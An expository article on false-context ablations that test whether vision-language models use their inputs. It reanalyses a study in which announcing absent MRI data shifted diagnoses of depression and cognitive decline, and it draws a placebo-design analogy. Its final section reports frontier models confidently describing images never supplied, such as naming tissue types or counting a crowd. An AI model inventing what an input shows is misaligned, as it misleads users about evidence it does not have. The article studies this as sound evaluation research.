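# False-context ablations: testing whether multimodal models use the content of their inputs

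## What the test asks and how its conditions are built

False-context ablations are controlled tests of whether a multimodal model, one that accepts more than one kind of input, uses the content of its inputs. The tester varies the prompt's description of the data independently of the data, for instance by writing that a brain scan is attached when nothing is. The models tested here are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text.

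Take the record of one patient, written out in sentences: age, years of schooling, answers to a questionnaire on resilience. A VLM has to put the patient in one of two categories, major depressive disorder or no disorder. Vu and Balloccu (2026), in *Prompts Without Evidence*, gave models this task with two prompts that differ in one phrase. The shorter prompt introduces the patient's clinical information. The longer one continues "and their MRI data (brain parcellation volume, visualization of brain regions)", and no MRI data follow. (MRI is magnetic resonance imaging; a parcellation divides the brain into regions, whose volumes one can then list.)

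An availability statement is a phrase or sentence that presents some data as provided. When the data are missing, it is a false availability statement. The text-only baseline is the record alone, with no availability statement and no image. The baseline prompt and the prompt with the false statement contain the same record, and the models always chose the most probable next word, so any difference between the two answers comes from the added statement. The usual demonstration that a model uses scans lacks this control, because researchers add the scans and attribute the increase in score to them.

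### What changes when someone adds an image

*The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and Ding, 2026) describes a design typical of current vision-language models. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own vector. A vision encoder turns an image into a list of vectors, and a projector then maps those vectors into the space of the text vectors, producing visual tokens. The model joins the text and visual tokens into one sequence, and every later layer applies the same weights to both. This design does not guarantee that the answer depends on the visual tokens, or that it depends on them only through what the picture shows.

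Adding a scan to a patient's record changes the input in four ways. The input gets longer. Its wording now implies that imaging data exist, since the prompt usually has to mention the scan. It also gains visual tokens, and those tokens encode this particular patient's brain. A higher score could come from any of these changes.

Unrelated text can change a model's answers even when nothing presents it as relevant to the image. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, asked four VLMs yes-or-no questions about images and appended an unrelated passage from WikiText, a corpus of encyclopedia prose. The passage appeared either alone or after a line introducing it as a caption "possibly related to the image". On the benchmark MME, the passage alone changed 4.3% of Qwen2-VL-7B's answers, and the passage introduced as a caption changed 42.0%. For InternVL3, the figures were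 7.8% alone and 7.9% as a caption. Added length and the claim of relevance therefore have separate effects, and their relative size depends on the model.

The effect of the extra text also has a direction. For each question the researchers computed a margin, m = log P(yes) − log P(no), which is positive when the model leans towards yes. The margin with the passage, m_c, turned out to be close to a straight-line function of the margin without it, m_0:

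m_c ≈ a · m_0 + b

For the model LLaVA-1.5-7B on the benchmark POPE, with the bare passage, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05, so a question needed an original margin above 1.05/0.55, or about 1.9, to keep its yes. Wang, Yao and colleagues offer a rough explanation for the change in margin. A model's attention over its input must sum to one, so new tokens take attention from the old ones, which shrinks the margin, and add their own effect on the answer, which shifts the margin. This explanation assumes that the old tokens' raw attention scores stay about the same.

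A larger sample will not average out a shift of that kind. The tester has to measure it with a control that adds words but makes no claim about the data. This control, called a null preamble, is a text irrelevant to the task, placed where the availability statement would be. Vu and Balloccu used one about the weather.

Visual tokens can also change a model's score regardless of what they encode. Wang, Wang and Ding ran 13 models on MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark of questions about pictures. Median accuracy was 85.4% with the correct image and 36.1% with an image from another question. In the median comparison, the wrong image was 5.0 percentage points worse than no visual tokens. The picture's content clearly mattered a great deal on this benchmark, but a tester cannot substitute an irrelevant picture for an absent one, because the two conditions can give different scores.

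### Removing inputs, and what removal leaves mixed together

Ablation removes a component or an input to test whether it is responsible for some behaviour. Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021) point out in *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?* that a merit of this method is that the hypothesis can fail, because if the behaviour survives, the missing part was not responsible for it.

The usual suspicion about VLMs is modality collapse, a multimodal model's failure to make meaningful use of one of its input types. In their survey *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?*, Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identify collapse when a model with one type of input scores about as well as a model with both. They attribute it to biased datasets, attention that favours text, training signals too coarse to tie words to parts of a picture, and tasks that need only one input. The last cause complicates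 the diagnosis, because a model that ignores the picture makes no mistake when the text is enough to determine the answer. The comparison can also mislead in the other direction, since a multimodal model may outscore a text-only one merely because it has more trainable parameters, even if its visual input is irrelevant.

Early research in visual question answering, the task of answering a written question about a picture, found that models could reach most of their accuracy without the picture. *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) reports that a model trained without images reached 17.15% accuracy, against 19.43% for the best model that had them. People who guessed without the images scored 7.86%. In *VQA* (2015), which introduced the dataset of that name, a network that read only the question scored 50.39% on open-ended answers, and adding image features raised this to 57.75%. A network that had only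 the image scored 28.13%, slightly below the 29.66% from answering "yes" to every question. People scored 40.81% without the picture and 83.30% with it, a much larger difference than the model showed.

Part of the explanation is that people tend to ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture when there is one, as *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (2019) notes, and answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" scores 87% without using the image. The successor dataset, VQA 2.0, paired each question with two similar images that have different answers. *Multi-modal Data Spectrum* (Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues, 2025) describes later work as a cat-and-mouse game, in which each new benchmark closes one shortcut and models find another. Only four of the 23 benchmarks it examined depended solely on the combination of image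 and question.

A question-only baseline of the 2015 kind is a separate model trained on text. It measures how well a dataset's questions can be answered without the picture, but not how a particular multimodal model uses the picture. Frank and colleagues tested trained multimodal models directly. They gave photographs with captions to five vision-and-language models of the period, all extensions of the text model BERT. They hid the words of a phrase in the caption and had the model predict them with the whole image available, with only the region of the matching object ablated, or with every region ablated. They replaced each ablated region's features with the dataset's average feature vector, which removed the region's information while keeping the input within the range the model was trained on.

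Ablating the whole image made word prediction worse by up to 25%. In the reverse test, where the models named an object in the image without the caption, the error measure rose by only 1% to 10%. The models therefore used images to predict words much more than they used captions to recognise objects. With the image ablated, they also did worse than a text-only BERT trained on the same captions, so a multimodal model without its image is a poor proxy for a model trained only on text.

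The models of 2021 filled in blanks and did not follow instructions, so their input contained no sentence about what the input was. A modern VLM has a prompt, so removing parts of the input is no longer enough. If the tester deletes the scan but keeps the sentence that announces it, the comparison measures what the scan contributes when the prompt already mentions one. If the tester deletes both, the comparison measures their combined effect. To isolate the effect of the sentence, the tester has to change it while the scan stays absent, which means adding something false to the input as well as removing something true.

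### The grid of preambles and images

Y(p, v) is the model's output under preamble p and image v. The preamble can be none, null (irrelevant text) or claim (an availability statement). The image can be none, wrong or correct. This gives nine conditions, and each effect of interest is the difference in output between two of them.

| Effect | Difference between cells |
|---|---|
| Effect of added text | Y(null, none) − Y(none, none) |
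| Claim effect | Y(claim, none) − Y(none, none) |
| Claim effect net of the null preamble | Y(claim, none) − Y(null, none) |
| Presence effect | Y(claim, wrong) − Y(claim, none) |
| Content effect | Y(claim, correct) − Y(claim, wrong) |

The claim effect is the change in output when a false statement that an image is available is added to the text-only baseline. The presence effect is the change from adding any image, regardless of what it shows, and the content effect is the change from replacing a wrong image with the correct one. The table calculates both image effects from the row with the claim, but the same differences can be calculated in the other rows. "Adding an image" combines four changes, which are added text, net claim, presence and content. They sum to exactly Y(claim, correct) − Y(none, none) because the intermediate cells cancel.

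Y can be a single answer, a probability, or a score over many records. For a diagnosis with two outcomes, precision is the share of patients labelled ill who are ill, and recall is the share of ill patients whom the model labels ill. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time on cases to which it gives a probability of 70%. Two common measures of calibration, both better when lower, are the expected calibration error, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over bands of confidence, and the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1).

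The grid below gives invented accuracies, in percent, for a fictitious model that classifies 200 records, half of them from ill patients.

| Preamble | No image | Wrong image | Correct image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 56 | 66 |
| Null | 54 | 55 | 65 |
| Claim | 67 | 70 | 72 |

Accuracy rises from 55% in the top left cell to 72% in the bottom right, and most of that 17-point gain comes from announcing a scan. Someone who ran only those two cells would attribute the whole gain to the scans. Adding a remark about the weather lowers accuracy by 1 point. Replacing the remark with an announcement of a scan raises it by 13, though the input still contains no scan. Attaching another patient's scan adds 3 points, and swapping it for the right one adds 2 more. The claim effect is 12 points against the baseline and 13 against the null preamble. The second figure is the better estimate of the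 effect of the claim itself, provided that the two preambles are similar in length and form.

A "wrong image" may be a blank rectangle, random noise, or a real picture of something else. On one task in *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025), GPT-4o scored 0.703 with no image, 0.633 with an empty image and 0.266 with an unrelated one, while Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.391 to 0.422 to 0.484 across the same conditions. Madaan and colleagues prefer a real picture from another item, arguing that blank inputs are unnatural and make models behave unpredictably. But in the larger models that Wang, Wang and Ding tested, those with three billion parameters or more, an irrelevant photograph lowered accuracy 5.4 points below the text-only level, compared with 0.4 for noise. Because the presence effect is always relative to the chosen wrong image, a tester ought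 to report which one was used.

The task in the cell with neither preamble nor image also has to make sense without a picture, as a patient record does. *MIRAGE* (2026) sent models questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" with nothing attached, to see whether they would describe the absent picture. Such a question implies that an X-ray exists, so using it here would put a claim in the supposedly neutral row.

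### The missing cell

Vu and Balloccu test all three preambles without an image, and they test the claim with both correct and wrong images. None of their conditions includes a scan that the prompt doesn't mention. This omission is understandable, since in practice a prompt that comes with a scan will refer to it. But without Y(none, correct), the experiment cannot show whether announcing the scan changes how the model uses it.

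In the invented grid that cell is 66. The interaction between claim and image is the difference between two differences:

[Y(claim, correct) − Y(claim, none)] − [Y(none, correct) − Y(none, none)] = (72 − 67) − (66 − 55) = −6

The scan adds 11 points when the prompt doesn't mention it and 5 when the prompt announces it. The content effect is 10 points in the row without a preamble but only 2 in the claim row, so a tester who saw only the claim row might conclude that the model hardly uses the content of scans. This fictitious model can gain a good deal from a scan, but the announcement alone produces much of the same gain.

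Other values of the missing cell would lead to different conclusions. If the value were 60, the scan would add 5 points with or without the announcement, and the two effects would add up. If it were 55, the scan would help only when the prompt mentioned it, which would suggest that the model needs direction to attend to an image. All three cases have the same values in the cells that the tester did run, so more records in those cells would make the estimates more precise but would not show which case is correct.

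The interaction also means that there is no single correct way to divide the 17 points between the claim and the scan. Adding the claim first gives it 12 points and the scan 5, while adding the scan first gives it 11 and the claim 6, and neither order is more correct. The effect of the claim without an image can be measured from the cells without one. If that effect is large, the claim can move the score with no data behind it. The incomplete grid cannot support a general statement about how much the image contributes.

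### The balanced placebo design

Psychologists have long had the same problem with people, who react both to a drug and to what they are told about it. They address it with the balanced placebo design, which varies what participants are told independently of what they receive. *Loss of Control Drinking In Alcoholics* (Miller, 1995) recounts the 1973 experiment by Marlatt, Demming and Reid that made the design common in alcohol research. The dominant view then was that alcohol itself set off uncontrolled drinking in alcoholics. The experimenters asked alcoholics and social drinkers to compare beverages in a supposed taste test. They told half of the participants that the drinks contained alcohol and the other half that they did not, and gave alcohol to half of each group. In both populations, the amount people drank depended on what they believed they were drinking. Later studies showed that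 the design can attribute an effect to either the belief or the drug. They found that expecting alcohol influenced aggression and anxiety, whereas the alcohol itself caused most of the impairment on motor and memory tasks.

Giving people a placebo and telling them it is the drug corresponds directly to a false availability statement in a VLM test, and giving them the drug and telling them it is a placebo corresponds roughly to the missing cell. *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response* (Enck, Klosterhalfen and Zipfel, 2011) describes an incomplete version of the placebo experiment, called the "half" design, in which everyone gets a placebo and half the participants are told it is the drug. This design is popular because it needs no approval for a drug study. It measures the effect of the words, but it cannot test the assumption behind ordinary drug trials that this effect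 and the drug's effect are additive.

That assumption can fail by a wide margin. In *Drug\*placebo interaction effect may bias clinical trials interpretation*, Hammami, Hammami and colleagues (2016) randomised 480 healthy volunteers in a study of hydroxyzine, a sedating antihistamine, and had them rate their drowsiness over seven hours. Among people who were told they were getting a placebo, the drug's own effect was 58.3 units (millimetres on the rating scale times hours). Adding the placebo effect gave 99.1. But people who got the drug and knew it were 139.7 units drowsier than people who got a placebo and knew it. The additional 40 or so units appeared only when people both took the drug and believed they were taking it. In a conventional blinded comparison, the estimated drug effect was 69.2, higher than 58.3, although the two confidence intervals overlap widely.

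A result for one drug may not hold for others. *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* (Atlas, 2023) reviews studies in which expectation and the opioid remifentanil had additive effects on pain, while with lidocaine, expectation changed pain only when participants had really received the drug. Remifentanil did interact with expectation when the outcome was attention. Similarly, a VLM that combines claim and image additively on one task may not do so on another, so the missing cell has to be run for each task.

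The parallel with the 1973 drinking experiment is inexact. "Told placebo" is an explicit denial, so its exact counterpart would be a prompt stating that no scan is attached, rather than one that doesn't mention a scan. Experimenters can disguise the taste of alcohol, but a model receives an image's tokens, so even an unannounced image gives some sign that imaging data exist. It was also natural to describe the drinkers' beliefs, but this is unnecessary for a VLM because the grid records only how outputs change with inputs.

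The test is in one respect easier to run on models than on people. Enck and colleagues warn that people who go through several conditions carry over what they learned from earlier ones, that sceptical participants may doubt what they hear, and that deceiving patients raises ethical objections. A VLM can process the same record under all nine conditions in separate runs and carries nothing over between them, so every contrast compares a record with itself. Filling the missing cell takes one more run per record.

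## Announcing brain scans that are not supplied

Vu and Balloccu ran the text-only baseline and the false availability statement on the records of 3,108 people. The records come from two research cohorts that also include brain scans, so the researchers could announce a scan and then supply it, withhold it or replace it.

### The cohorts and their records

Vu and Balloccu used 701 patients with active major depression and 1,071 healthy controls from FOR2107, a German multicentre study of the neurobiology of mood disorders. They also used 487 participants with cognitive decline and 849 with normal cognition from OASIS-3, a long-term dataset from Washington University's Knight Alzheimer Disease Research Center. In each cohort, the model has to decide which of the two groups each person belongs to. Both datasets require a formal application and forbid redistribution, so the models are unlikely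 to have seen the records in training.

The researchers rewrote each person's table entries as sentences. A FOR2107 record covers age, schooling, household, life events, drinking habits, and answers to questionnaires on resilience, stress and social support. An OASIS-3 record includes medical history, eyesight, marital status and living situation. On the advice of clinical psychology experts, the researchers left out features that would make the task trivial, such as suicidal thoughts.

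The remaining text is informative. The FOR2107 questionnaires include the item "I like myself", and the OASIS-3 records state how independent the person is. The largest model tested reached an F1 of 0.828 on FOR2107 from the written records alone. The published list of variables also includes "Patient grouping or diagnosis", but this is presumably the label the models had to predict, since a model given it would make almost no mistakes.

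The scans in FOR2107, by contrast, seem to be of little use for diagnosing an individual patient, so the cohort suits this test. Vu and Balloccu cite two studies by Winter and colleagues. In the first, single brain measures gave accuracies of 54–56%. The second tried about four million machine-learning models and reached at most 62%. If adding such scans raises a VLM's score steeply, the information in them is unlikely to be the cause.

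This argument is weaker for OASIS-3. The two earlier studies concern depression, whereas brain shrinkage is a well-known sign of Alzheimer's disease, so a scan might help a model recognise cognitive decline. The comparison between the baseline and the false statement does not depend on whether a scan would help, because neither condition contains one.

### Five conditions and two kinds of false statement

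The main experiment has five conditions, which Vu and Balloccu number C1 to C5.

| Condition | Written record | MRI phrase | Picture | Regional brain volumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | yes | no | none | no |
| C2 | yes | yes | none | no |
| C3 | yes | yes | patient's scan | no |
| C4 | yes | yes | patient's scan | yes |
| C5 | yes | yes | unrelated image | yes |

The scan image shows three perpendicular slices through the brain. A text description gives the volumes of 48 cortical regions. In C5, a photograph of a dog or a stylised science-fiction brain replaces the scan. C1 is the text-only baseline, and the claim effect is the difference between C2 and C1.

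C1 and C2 both ask for a category and a short explanation, but C2 adds a phrase announcing the patient's MRI data, which it describes as regional brain volumes and a picture of the brain. The phrase is false in C2, which includes neither, half true in C3, which includes only the picture, and true in C4, which includes both.

The phrase in C2 is false only as a description of the input. The patient did have a structural MRI scan, which shows brain anatomy, but the researchers withheld it. In a separate ablation, they announce functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. No condition in the study supplies functional data, so the fMRI statement would be false in all of them.

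Vu and Balloccu tested 12 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Their data agreements kept them from testing closed commercial systems, so the results do not cover the strongest models of 2026. The models used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Every answer starts in a fixed format, with the category before the explanation, and the researchers could read a category from all of them.

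### What the MRI phrase did to twelve models

The table gives F1 for the ill group in each cohort. A number followed by B at the end of a model's name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | FOR2107 C1 | FOR2107 C2 | Change | OASIS-3 C1 | OASIS-3 C2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.153 | 0.728 | +0.575 | 0.262 | 0.589 | +0.327 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.064 | 0.480 | +0.416 | 0.504 | 0.541 | +0.037 |
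| InternVL3.5-4B | 0.000 | 0.255 | +0.255 | 0.616 | 0.636 | +0.020 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.559 | 0.729 | +0.170 | 0.773 | 0.584 | −0.189 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 0.521 | 0.640 | +0.119 | 0.278 | 0.397 | +0.119 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.588 | 0.680 | +0.092 | 0.602 | 0.555 | −0.047 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.744 | 0.823 | +0.079 | 0.582 | 0.767 | +0.185 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.749 | 0.820 | +0.071 | 0.539 | 0.534 | −0.005 |
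| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.828 | 0.844 | +0.016 | 0.786 | 0.778 | −0.008 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.795 | 0.802 | +0.007 | 0.359 | 0.465 | +0.106 |
| LLaVA-OV-1.5-4B | 0.663 | 0.592 | −0.071 | 0.680 | 0.615 | −0.065 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.546 | 0.281 | −0.265 | 0.090 | 0.028 | −0.062 |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B gained the most. On FOR2107, adding a phrase about data missing from the prompt raised its F1 from 0.153 to 0.728, almost matching the 0.749 that Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model ten times its size, reached from the records alone. The gain of "up to 58% F1" in the paper's abstract is a difference in F1 points, and the relative increase is several times larger.

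Ministral-3-3B rose from 0.064 to 0.480, GLM-4.1V-9B from 0.521 to 0.640, and InternVL3.5-4B from zero to 0.255. InternVL3.5-4B scored zero in C1 because it correctly identified no depressed patients, and its accuracy of 60.4% is what a model would get by labelling everyone a healthy control.

These low starting scores partly explain the large gains. Randomly labelling 40% of FOR2107 participants as depressed, which matches the true proportion, would give an F1 of about 0.40. Vu and Balloccu's random baseline of 0.52 is a weighted average over both groups, while the scores in the table are for the ill group alone. The three models that scored below 0.2 in C1 gained the most. They had hardly ever answered "depressed", and the phrase made them give that answer more often.

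On FOR2107, ten models improved and two got worse, with a median change of +0.09. On OASIS-3, six improved and six got worse, with a median change of +0.01. Four models improved on one cohort and got worse on the other, so a positive claim effect in one cohort does not predict a positive effect in the other.

Vu and Balloccu emphasise that smaller models respond more than larger ones, which they attribute to the larger models' better use of the written record. Small models did change most on FOR2107, where the five models with four billion parameters or fewer had the three largest gains and the only two losses. Qwen3-VL-2B, the smallest model, fell from 0.546 to 0.281 because it labelled about 120 people depressed in C2, compared with about 320 in C1. Size and starting score also vary together in this sample. The small models that gained had almost no success in C1, whereas Qwen3-VL-2B started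 with a moderate score and had more room to fall.

The scores of some larger models hardly changed. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score moved by 0.016 on FOR2107 and by 0.008 in the other direction on OASIS-3. Other models' scores changed a lot on OASIS-3, where Qwen3-VL-32B gained 0.185 and InternVL3.5-14B dropped from 0.773 to 0.584. InternVL3.5-14B's scores imply that it labelled about 390 of the 1,336 participants as declining in C1 and about 1,100 in C2.

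A poor classifier can also have a stable F1. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's F1 on OASIS-3 changed by only 0.005, but the model labelled nearly everyone as declining in C1 and virtually everyone in C2, so the phrase could change its score very little.

Vu and Balloccu call the result a scaffold effect. They argue that the models have learned to associate announcements of brain imaging with a different way of processing the record, and they suggest that the preamble fits OASIS-3 less well because they developed it on FOR2107. Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. Doctors tend to order scans for people they suspect are ill, so in ordinary medical text a mention of a scan makes illness more likely. A model that had learned this association would answer "ill" more often after the phrase. This would improve the results of a model that had been missing most of the patients, but worsen those of a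 model that already had a good balance between missed patients and false alarms. The association would not explain the result for Qwen3-VL-2B, which answered "depressed" less often.

### How large the changes are compared with chance

Greedy decoding removes one source of chance, but another sample of patients could still have given a different result. The published accuracies allow a rough check. Suppose that out of n records, the phrase corrects b that the model had got wrong and spoils c that it had got right. The change in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately

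√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The accuracies determine b − c but not b + c, which is at most the total number of errors in the two conditions. This limit holds because the phrase can correct only records the model got wrong in C1, and every record it spoils is an error in C2. Setting b + c to this maximum gives the widest possible 95% interval under the approximation.

| Model and cohort | Accuracy in C1 (%) | Accuracy in C2 (%) | Change (points) | Widest 95% interval |
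|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, FOR2107 | 63.7 | 81.6 | +17.9 | +14.6 to +21.2 |
| Ministral-3-3B, FOR2107 | 61.7 | 69.1 | +7.4 | +3.5 to +11.3 |
| InternVL3.5-4B, FOR2107 | 60.4 | 66.0 | +5.6 | +1.6 to +9.6 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B, FOR2107 | 74.0 | 78.1 | +4.1 | +0.9 to +7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, FOR2107 | 86.8 | 87.0 | +0.2 | −2.2 to +2.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, FOR2107 | 73.8 | 66.7 | −7.1 | −10.7 to −3.5 |
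| InternVL3.5-14B, OASIS-3 | 85.0 | 50.5 | −34.5 | −38.4 to −30.6 |

Only the interval for Qwen2.5-VL-72B includes zero, so the losses of Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL3.5-14B are as hard to attribute to chance as the other models' gains. The largest change in accuracy in this table is a loss.

The gains look smaller when measured by accuracy. Ministral-3-3B's F1 rose more than sevenfold, while its accuracy rose by 7.4 points. F1 for the ill group is very sensitive when a model starts out identifying almost no patients. The intervals reflect only the choice of patients, and these runs used a single wording of the MRI phrase, so they don't show how much the effect would vary with another wording.

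### The share of the gain due to the phrase

According to the paper's abstract, mentioning MRI data accounts for 70–80% of the shift that the full imaging condition produces. The calculation covers the two models with the largest gains on FOR2107 and uses the probability that each assigns to depression relative to the other label. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the phrase alone raised this probability by 0.458 on average, and the phrase together with the scan and volumes raised it by 0.636, so the phrase accounts for 72% of the shift. For Ministral-3-3B, the figures are 0.215 and 0.295, or 73%. The upper end of the range matches a different measure in a third model, InternVL3.5-4B, where 79.5% of the improvement in calibration came with the phrase alone.

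Vu and Balloccu caution that the estimate may not hold for all models, and the F1 scores support this caution. For InternVL3.5-14B on FOR2107, the phrase raised F1 by 0.170, but the full condition was only 0.028 above the baseline, so the phrase's share of that gain would be about 600%. Such a percentage makes sense only when the phrase and the data change the score in the same direction.

The picture accounted for more than a third of the gain even in Ministral-3-3B's F1 scores on FOR2107, which rose from 0.064 to 0.480 with the phrase and then to 0.723 with the picture of the scan. This does not show that the model used what the scan depicts, since it still scored 0.675 with an unrelated image and the true volumes.

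The percentages also depend on counting the phrase's effect before the scan's. Counting them in the reverse order would require a condition that supplies the scan without announcing it, and the study has none.

### Announcing functional MRI

The fMRI ablation uses Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Ministral-3-3B in both cohorts. A model cannot distinguish data that the researchers withheld from data that they never had, because neither is in its input. The ablation is therefore mainly useful for testing whether a second announcement, of a different kind of scan, has a similar effect.

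| Model and cohort | F1, record alone | F1, MRI announced | F1, fMRI announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, FOR2107 | 0.153 | 0.728 | 0.702 |
| Ministral-3-3B, FOR2107 | 0.064 | 0.480 | 0.361 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, OASIS-3 | 0.262 | 0.589 | 0.379 |
| Ministral-3-3B, OASIS-3 | 0.504 | 0.541 | 0.569 |

All four scores rose above the baseline. A preamble about the weather lowered all four, so the gains did not come from simply adding text. On FOR2107, the fMRI statement produced 95% of the MRI phrase's gain in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 71% in Ministral-3-3B.

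The results on OASIS-3 are less uniform. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, announcing fMRI produced only about a third of the gain from announcing MRI. In Ministral-3-3B, it produced a larger gain than announcing MRI, but both gains were small. A general reaction to any mention of brain imaging would not by itself predict such different ratios. The fMRI statement, which Vu and Balloccu give as "fMRI data is included," is shorter than the MRI phrase and mentions neither volumes nor a picture, so the differences could come from the wording as well as the type of scan.

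They also write that on FOR2107 the fMRI statement recovers most of the gain from the full imaging condition. This is true of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which scored 0.723 in C4. But Ministral-3-3B scored 0.677 in C4, a gain of 0.613 over its baseline, and the fMRI statement produced a gain of 0.297, slightly less than half as much.

Both models were in the ablation because they had reacted strongly to the MRI phrase on FOR2107. The ablation can show that their reaction extends to another announcement and another cohort, but it doesn't estimate how strongly a typical VLM would react. Running it on Qwen3-VL-2B would have been informative, because a drop after the fMRI statement would suggest that this model's loss is also a reaction to announcements of imaging.

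### Models trained on medical data

A model trained on many real scans and clinical records might react less to a mere mention of MRI. Vu and Balloccu tested this with MedGemma, Google's open-weight medical VLM, in versions with 4 and 27 billion parameters. Its image encoder was trained on medical images, including radiology, and its language component on medical text and clinical records.

| Version and cohort | F1 in C1 | F1 in C2 | F1 in C3 | F1 in C4 | F1 in C5 |
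|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, FOR2107 | 0.130 | 0.100 | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| 27B, FOR2107 | 0.467 | 0.582 | 0.625 | 0.386 | 0.322 |
| 4B, OASIS-3 | 0.739 | 0.739 | 0.413 | 0.591 | 0.576 |
| 27B, OASIS-3 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.606 | 0.443 | 0.400 |

On FOR2107, the phrase raised the larger MedGemma's F1 by 0.115, about as much as it raised GLM-4.1V-9B's, so medical training had not prevented the effect. The smaller MedGemma identified few depressed patients in C1 and almost none when a picture was present.

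On OASIS-3 the phrase had no effect on either version. Precision, recall and accuracy were also the same in C1 and C2, and Vu and Balloccu report byte-identical outputs. Adding an image, however, changed both versions' results a great deal, in opposite directions. Vu and Balloccu conclude that MedGemma's predictions seem to depend on the presence and form of the image input, not on how the prompt describes the data.

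At face value, the identical outputs on OASIS-3 are the study's clearest case of a zero claim effect, but they may result from a technical error that sent the C1 prompt to the models in both conditions. Each output includes a free-text explanation, and a change in the prompt usually alters at least a few words somewhere in 1,336 explanations, even if every label stays the same. The same two versions also reacted to the same phrase on FOR2107. Comparing the stored prompts would show whether the error occurred. Until someone does so, the OASIS-3 result is weak evidence that medical training protects a model from false availability statements.

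### Tests on other models and inputs

Vu and Balloccu's two tasks are binary and pair a written record with structural MRI, so they do not show whether the effect extends to other kinds of imaging or to tasks with more possible answers. Several other 2026 experiments are relevant to that question, although they vary different parts of the input.

The study closest in subject, *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026), used 2,548 yes-or-no questions from the chest X-ray collection MIMIC-CXR. A medical model given only the question text scored 55.3% on the pooled questions, beating two of the multimodal systems. One multimodal model answered "yes" whatever the image showed. Where the image was necessary, the best multimodal system was 10.4% ahead of the text-only model in balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight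 to the two possible answers.

These results support the suspicion that a medical VLM can appear to read images while answering from the text. They do not measure a claim effect, because a question that names a finding already gives the model information it can use to answer. In the brain-scan study, C1 and C2 use the same record and differ only in the announcement.

In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) varied the prompt wording, the clinical history and whether the image matched the text. They found that text dominated the models' decisions even when visual evidence was available, and that irrelevant reports heavily influenced the models. Minor changes to the prompt could reverse predictions that had been correct based on the image. These results make it more plausible that an eleven-word phrase can change a diagnosis.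 However, a model that is sensitive to many small changes of wording may not be reacting to the claim about the MRI in particular.

*HalluAudio* (2026), a benchmark for audio-language models, includes a recording with no intelligible speech and asks what the speaker says in it. Qwen2-Audio-7B answered that the speaker says "Kids are talking by the door", and GPT-4o-Audio-Preview produced a sentence about rising tuition costs. Step-Audio-2-Mini correctly reported white noise, and Kimi-Audio-7B answered that it did not know. The question presupposes speech much as the MRI phrase presupposes a scan, but here the model does receive a recording and the false premise is about its content, whereas the MRI phrase is false about whether there are any data at all. A single example also gives no rate of error.

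A direct replication would have to keep a written record fixed and add only the false statement. For a heart patient, the statement could announce an electrocardiogram that is missing from the prompt. In a system that answers from retrieved documents, it could announce search results when there are none. In both cases, the task must be answerable from the remaining text, as it is for the FOR2107 records.

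## Missing images: saying nothing, claiming an attachment or admitting the absence

A VLM can classify the patient records in the brain-scan study without a scan, because the text alone is informative. But a question such as "What is the license plate number shown?" can't be answered without the picture, and its wording implies that a picture is present. A tester who removes the picture can handle its absence in three ways. With silent omission, the tester leaves the question unchanged. With a false availability statement, the tester adds a claim that the image is available, for instance that one file is attached. With stated absence, the tester tells the model that the image is missing, usually with an instruction to guess.

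The model receives no image in any of the three cases, but its answers differ from case to case. The main evidence comes from *MIRAGE*, a 2026 study by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University that tested commercial models such as GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

### Phantom-0 and the mirage rate

The Stanford researchers' test set, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions and no images. The questions are divided equally among 20 categories, with subjects from chest X-rays and tissue slides to birds, circuit diagrams and paintings. The researchers sent each question as written, with no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message). If a question also made sense as general knowledge, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added "Answer based on the image."

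A mirage is an answer that describes or relies on an image that was never supplied, without expressing doubt. When asked to identify the tissue in a missing slide image, GPT-5 named kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, each citing supposedly visible structures. Gemini-3-Pro said there were ninety-eight people in a missing image of a crowd. Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages from ordinary hallucinations, in which a model adds false details to a description of an image it did receive.

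GPT-5 judged whether each response mentioned a missing image or showed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the percentage of responses in which it found neither. Every frontier model tested averaged more than 60% across the categories.

The judge checks whether a reply admits that the image is missing, but a mirage is defined as a reply that describes an image or relies on one. A confident answer from general knowledge therefore counts as a mirage and raises the rate, as would an empty reply. The sample size also limits precision. At a rate of 60%, the 95% interval is about ±7 points for 200 questions and about ±30 points for the ten questions in a single category. The overall result is reliable, but differences between categories for one model mean little.

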